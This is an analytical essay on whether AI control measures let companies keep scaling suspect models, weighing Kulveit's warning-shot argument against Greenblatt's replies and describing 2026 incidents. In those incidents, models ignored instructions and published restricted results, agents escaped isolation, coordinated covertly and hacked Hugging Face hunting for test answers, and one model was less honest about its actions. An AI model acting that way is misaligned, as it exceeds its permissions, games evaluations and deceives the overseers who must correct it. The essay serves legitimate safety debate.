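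Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AIs could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time on a test called CORE-Bench, and that fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. But it acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. To judge whether alignment is catching up, outsiders would need that evidence for safety and capabilities research separately.

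Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AIs do much of the development while people still set the direction of research, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. People could still decide to put far more of that work into alignment. In the third, AIs design their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is least certain whether people could solve alignment in this third case, because rare faults might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

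Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option of verifiably slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. This partly meets what Lucius asked of control's advocates, but supporting the option is weaker than committing to use it.

The agreement needed for such a pause may be the hardest part to speed up. According to The Next Web, Anthropic observes that even self-improving AIs could not make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. Legislation and treaties also take time, because people have to persuade one another. In the race example, a tenfold speed-up shortens the pause governments must agree on from 15 years to 1.5, but it also cuts the time they have to agree from five years to six months.

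## Whether control gives companies permission to scale

How far a company slows down depends partly on how dangerous its AIs seem to it and to the public. Control could make them seem less dangerous than they are and so encourage the company to build stronger ones. This might happen in three ways:

- Control makes a suspect model usable, so the company keeps it instead of retiring it.
- Control prevents small accidents that would have alarmed the public.
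- Control lets AI systems grow more powerful before they fail, so the failure does more damage.

All of these could happen while every safeguard does exactly what its designers intended.

### Keeping a suspect model in use

Suppose a company suspects that its best model is scheming. It can retire the model, try to retrain it, or keep using it as before. Control adds the option of using it with monitoring and restrictions. That makes people safer if the company would otherwise have used the model without them, but not if it would have retired it.

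Some AI companies' policies make safeguards an explicit condition for continuing development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk when a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that other companies' policies also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards fell short. Under such rules, better control can allow a company to continue when it would otherwise have to stop. But without the rules, a company with inadequate safeguards might not stop at all.

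Kulveit's low opinion of AI companies weakens this objection. In the comments on *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, he asked Greenblatt whether any company would shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work or running unmonitored copies of itself. Kulveit expected none to do anything so drastic. If he is right, companies will keep suspect models with or without control. The objection applies best to a company that would retire a model it suspects but would not doubt its own safeguards.

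A model that stays in use can also influence the people around it. Kulveit expects AIs to have a lot of influence inside AI companies, for example through long conversations with staff about alignment. He thinks typical control measures would miss this influence, and he suspects the more important line of defence is between the companies and the rest of the world. Greenblatt thought control could cover this danger too, by studying whether AIs lead people astray in damaging ways. Kulveit doubted anyone could easily measure that.

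### Accidents that would have alarmed the public

Kulveit's main argument is that control could prevent useful warning shots. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment goes well, and that if alignment goes badly, control mostly stops AIs that the rest of the world would have stopped anyway. Any single agent would struggle to overthrow the Chinese government, for example, and many other institutions would resist an AI that tried to seize power. If an AI escaped and then failed, Kulveit expects the visible damage would frighten people into serious action.

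He doesn't expect the same reaction if control stops an attempt. A full account could threaten the company's existence, so he expects the company to say something vague about its safety systems working as designed. He points out that in aviation, people often knew about a problem before an accident, but governments acted only after passengers had died.

He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years. The dam is too small for a fifty-year flood, and might burst and make the flood worse. Because the river now seems safe, people build houses close to it, and the big flood destroys more than it would have without the dam.

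In Kulveit's dam analogy, the dam stops the small floods that would have warned people, and people trust it too much. But they can still measure the river. Similarly, if companies published every serious attempt that their safeguards caught, people could learn from the attempts without suffering the damage. Kulveit's argument therefore depends on companies hiding or playing down what they catch, or on people ignoring near misses.

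One commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots, and the commenter replied that Kulveit was still asking people not to prevent them. In the commenter's version of the story, several houses already stand by the river, and Kulveit refuses to protect them because he predicts that other people will respond foolishly. The commenter distrusted plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes, because people easily fool themselves with such plans.

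### Greenblatt's replies to Kulveit

Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misbehaviour were to avoid looking for it and hope that some of it became a public incident.

Greenblatt also asked which events Kulveit had in mind. Control would destroy a valuable warning shot only if it prevented an event that would have provoked a strong response and carried little risk of catastrophe. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escapes, gathers some resources and causes obvious damage, but has almost no chance of taking over. He thought this unlikely, because he expected AIs to avoid killing people or causing other clear damage until they had a plausible chance of taking over.

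Most of what a scheming AI could usefully do would also happen inside the company. It might use the company's computers without permission, sabotage research, or manipulate the staff. The public would never see these acts, so only the company could catch them. Among the strategies Greenblatt listed, only escape might provoke a much stronger reaction if people caught it late. He added that in fairly desperate situations he did not consider preventing escape one of control's highest priorities, so the two have less to disagree about.

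Greenblatt then asked whether Kulveit would favour publishing very capable AIs for anyone to run. If an escaped AI provides a useful warning, publishing one deliberately should be even better, since it also helps outside researchers. Greenblatt found this position coherent, but he expected it to lead to a great many deaths and make a slowdown nearly impossible.

Kulveit distrusted the method of listing ways an AI might fail. He thought seeking power invisibly was much harder than seeking it visibly, so even quite clever AIs would make mistakes that people noticed. He thought control would delay these attempts until AIs were smarter and sneakier. He expected incidents of every size between minor trouble and takeover, and cited Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that unsettled users in 2023, as an early example. Greenblatt doubted that Sydney had done much to change how society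 treats AI.

Greenblatt and Kulveit also meant different things by "getting evidence". Greenblatt was mostly thinking of an AI company catching its own model, while Kulveit cared about whether the public would find out.

### Growing stronger before failing

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument, which would apply even if companies disclosed everything. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. Falling from four feet would break a few bones, but falling from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

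Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

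They consider three ways to respond. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that a failure will happen but try to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Holists would judge a safety measure by all its consequences, not just the size of the first failure. For instance, people might learn from a failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh its disasters.

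Cappelen and colleagues think all three responses face the same difficulties. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can become. Safety also takes precision, whereas almost any uncontrolled use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger grow at about the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, with worse results each time.

The first premise is the weakest, because these difficulties make failure likely but not certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI without a safety measure is sure to fail and do 10 units of damage. With the measure, a failure would do 15 units. If failure is still certain, the measure makes things worse. But if the measure gives the AI an even chance of never failing, the expected damage falls to 7.5.

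Whether failure is nearly certain also depends on how long the danger lasts. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century, but only about 5% over five years. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Advocates of control hope to use it for a few years and then hand over to trustworthy AIs. They think the danger will then end for good. Anyone who thinks it will never end should find the philosophers' argument much more persuasive, though the argument then looks like a better reason to stop developing more powerful AI than to withhold safety work. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

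They also concede a point that helps control. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could grab them as she fell, so they might be a great idea even if she fell from further up. Much of control resembles the handles, because the safeguards that let a company use a stronger AI are also supposed to limit what that AI can do if it turns out to be hostile.

### How much later harm would cancel the benefit

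A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large these side effects would have to be. In the two-phase model used earlier, suppose control raises the chance of surviving the early phase from 90% to 95%. If the chance of surviving the later phase is 60%, the chance of surviving both rises from 54% to 57%.

If control also makes the later phase more dangerous, the gain disappears once the later chance of survival falls from 60% to 0.54/0.95, or about 56.8%. That is a relative drop of only about 5%. More generally, if control cuts the early risk from r to q, it does net harm once the later chance of survival falls by more than (r − q)/(1 − q) relative to its original value.

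| Early risk without control | Early risk with control | Fall in later survival that cancels the gain | Example, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% of its value | 59.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 25.0% | 45.0% |

If the risk from early AIs is low, control has less benefit, so a smaller harm is enough to cancel it. Someone who thinks early AIs will rarely scheme should therefore worry more about losing warning shots than someone who expects scheming to be common.

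The same method can show what share of warning shots control could prevent before it did net harm. Suppose that later survival is 55% without a public warning shot and 75% after one, and that without control the chance of a warning shot is 25%. Average later survival is then 60%. If control prevented every warning shot, later survival would fall to 55%, and overall survival would drop from 54% to about 52%. If control prevented half of them, overall survival would rise slightly, to almost 55%. Control does net harm in this example only if it prevents more than about 63% of the warning shots.

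Honest disclosure of caught attempts could make up for some of them. If control prevented every accident, but half of the caught attempts alarmed people as much as accidents would have, control would still come out slightly ahead. The example also favors Kulveit's argument, because it leaves out the people a warning shot might kill and any useful alignment research that control makes possible.

### Why the objection also applies to alignment work

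Alignment research can have all three side effects. A training method that makes today's models more honest also makes them easier to sell, prevents embarrassing accidents, and lets companies move on to stronger models. When Kulveit brought up Sydney, Greenblatt pointed out that almost any work on an AI's behaviour, not just control, would have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues direct their argument at alignment as well, and mention attempts to teach AIs human values and make their workings understandable.

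*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* anticipates this reply. Kulveit objects to measures that work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. He thinks some kinds of alignment research will carry over to much stronger AIs better than others, and he makes a similar exception for methods of confining AIs that rest on formal proofs or theory.

On that test, control does badly against superintelligence, but a lot of alignment work might do no better. If Wentworth is right that most current alignment work won't carry over to different AIs, Kulveit's argument counts against most of the field. It would then be a reason to prefer political efforts to slow AI development, and research with a good chance of working on a superintelligence, to control and everyday alignment training.

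### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

Events in 2026 provide a first test of these predictions. OpenAI paused and then restored internal access to a model built for long-running tasks. It reported in July that the model had gone beyond its instructions. On one task, the model was supposed to share its results only inside the company, but it published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, but this one kept trying.

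Before restoring access, OpenAI tested its new monitoring, which can stop a session and alert the user. The test used a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

This looks like the first of the three side effects, in which a company keeps a suspect model because it can guard it. But OpenAI also retrained the model, and nobody knows whether it would have retired the model without better monitoring. The company gave specific examples, so it was less vague than Kulveit predicted, though it presented the episode as a success for limited, monitored use.

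The incident on the public website did not alarm outsiders either. A public accident warns people only if they recognise it as an accident. Several people working on the same problem saw the model's method and used it in their own entries, presumably without knowing the model had disobeyed its instructions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more serious accident happened the same month, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised some of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

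Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. They were not trying to seize power, but they worked together on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI let three outside investigators, including Greenblatt, work at its offices for a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used an unauthorised message board.

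OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. The behaviour had appeared in its research systems more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

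OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's released products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. If that is true and somebody had acted on the alert, ordinary control measures would probably have prevented the most informative AI accident so far. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

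What the public could learn still depended on OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* nevertheless thought the terms of access were extremely restrictive, and wanted laws that would force companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents if they did not volunteer.

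METR has since called for independent investigators to examine what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If governments required such investigations, Kulveit would have less reason to fear that companies will play down the attempts they catch.

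### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI responded to the intrusion by suspending some work with its strongest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It cited both the intrusion and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

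In the statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used tools. It now required such monitoring for its more capable models and estimated that this would take roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. So for a short time, control slowed the development of more capable models and gave alignment researchers priority.

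In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that during the pause, teams of AI agents attacked the company's defences at its request and found several ways out. OpenAI closed these and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

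Both pauses fit the permission objection in one respect. OpenAI stopped because its safeguards were inadequate and resumed once it judged them good enough, not because it had shown that its models were aligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is fairly direct about this, explaining that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It adds that the new requirements slow the company's releases but provide "greater confidence to safely move forward".

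The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the objection less well. OpenAI decided in September not to release the model after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could have tried to release it with stronger safeguards but chose not to. But it hoped to base future models on the same underlying model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

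Competition seems to be another reason for companies to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company with this exception can continue development even if its safeguards are too weak, so it does not need control to justify doing so.

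Anthropic did slow down later in the year. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. The company also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said this delay was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

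### Making companies prove that training is safe

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

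Under the OpenAI principles described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case and any incident response, and this would count in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

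A safety case gives a company permission to continue training, so it could make the problem worse if it made unsafe training look justified. But it would also make stopping the default, because the company would have to justify continuing. Much depends on who judges the safety case. Under the September proposal, the company's own executives would judge it, and they may also want the next model.

By December, OpenAI was proposing industry-wide standards. InfoCom reported that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned AI could escape human control if it became too far superior to people. They did not settle who would enforce the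 limits or what role governments would play. Under this plan, companies would still need adequate safeguards to scale, but a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage against its rivals.

Governments have done less than the companies. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the intrusion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The intrusion was only one of many reasons for concern about AI at the time.

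### How well the incidents fit the two forecasts

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence so far for Kulveit's argument. It met all the conditions Greenblatt had set for a valuable warning shot that control might have prevented. Better safeguards would probably have stopped it, it posed little risk of a takeover, and it led to costly pauses and demands for outside investigation. Greenblatt had written that he didn't expect public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it was too late, but this one was public, though nobody died.

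The agents in the intrusion were trying to get a good test score and had no long-term plan to gain power, so this was not the kind of event that most worried Greenblatt. He had raised the possibility of such an event in 2025, when he asked whether Kulveit was thinking of AIs that cause damage without any sensible strategy. An AI planning a takeover would have had more reason to stay hidden. The intrusion therefore shows that clumsy AIs can provide public warnings, but not that capable schemers will.

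Other parts of the story support Greenblatt. The evidence was in OpenAI's own systems from May, so closer monitoring could have revealed the problem two months earlier, without any harm to Hugging Face. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI searched its records after the intrusion, found other cases of unauthorised activity, and informed more than 100 organisations. Some of them might never have found out without that search.

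The September incident may support him less than it first seems to. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, yet it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, so an incident with little visible damage can produce a strong reaction. But the company was already under scrutiny because of the public accident in July. Without that accident, it might have fixed the fault quietly and carried on, as Kulveit would expect.

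We cannot isolate the effect of control from the events of 2026. OpenAI changed its monitoring, security and alignment training at about the same time, while it was also learning how capable Astra was. The July agents ran under reduced safeguards, so the intrusion shows what can happen when control is weak, not how a company behaves when it has strong control and trusts it. Outsiders also know only about the incidents that somebody found and chose to disclose.

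A better test would compare incidents that did damage in public with similar ones that safeguards stopped in time, at similar companies. If the companies whose safeguards worked published the details and slowed down about as much as the others, Kulveit's fear would look exaggerated. If they mentioned the incidents briefly and went on to the next model, he would have good evidence that control can suppress the reaction people need.
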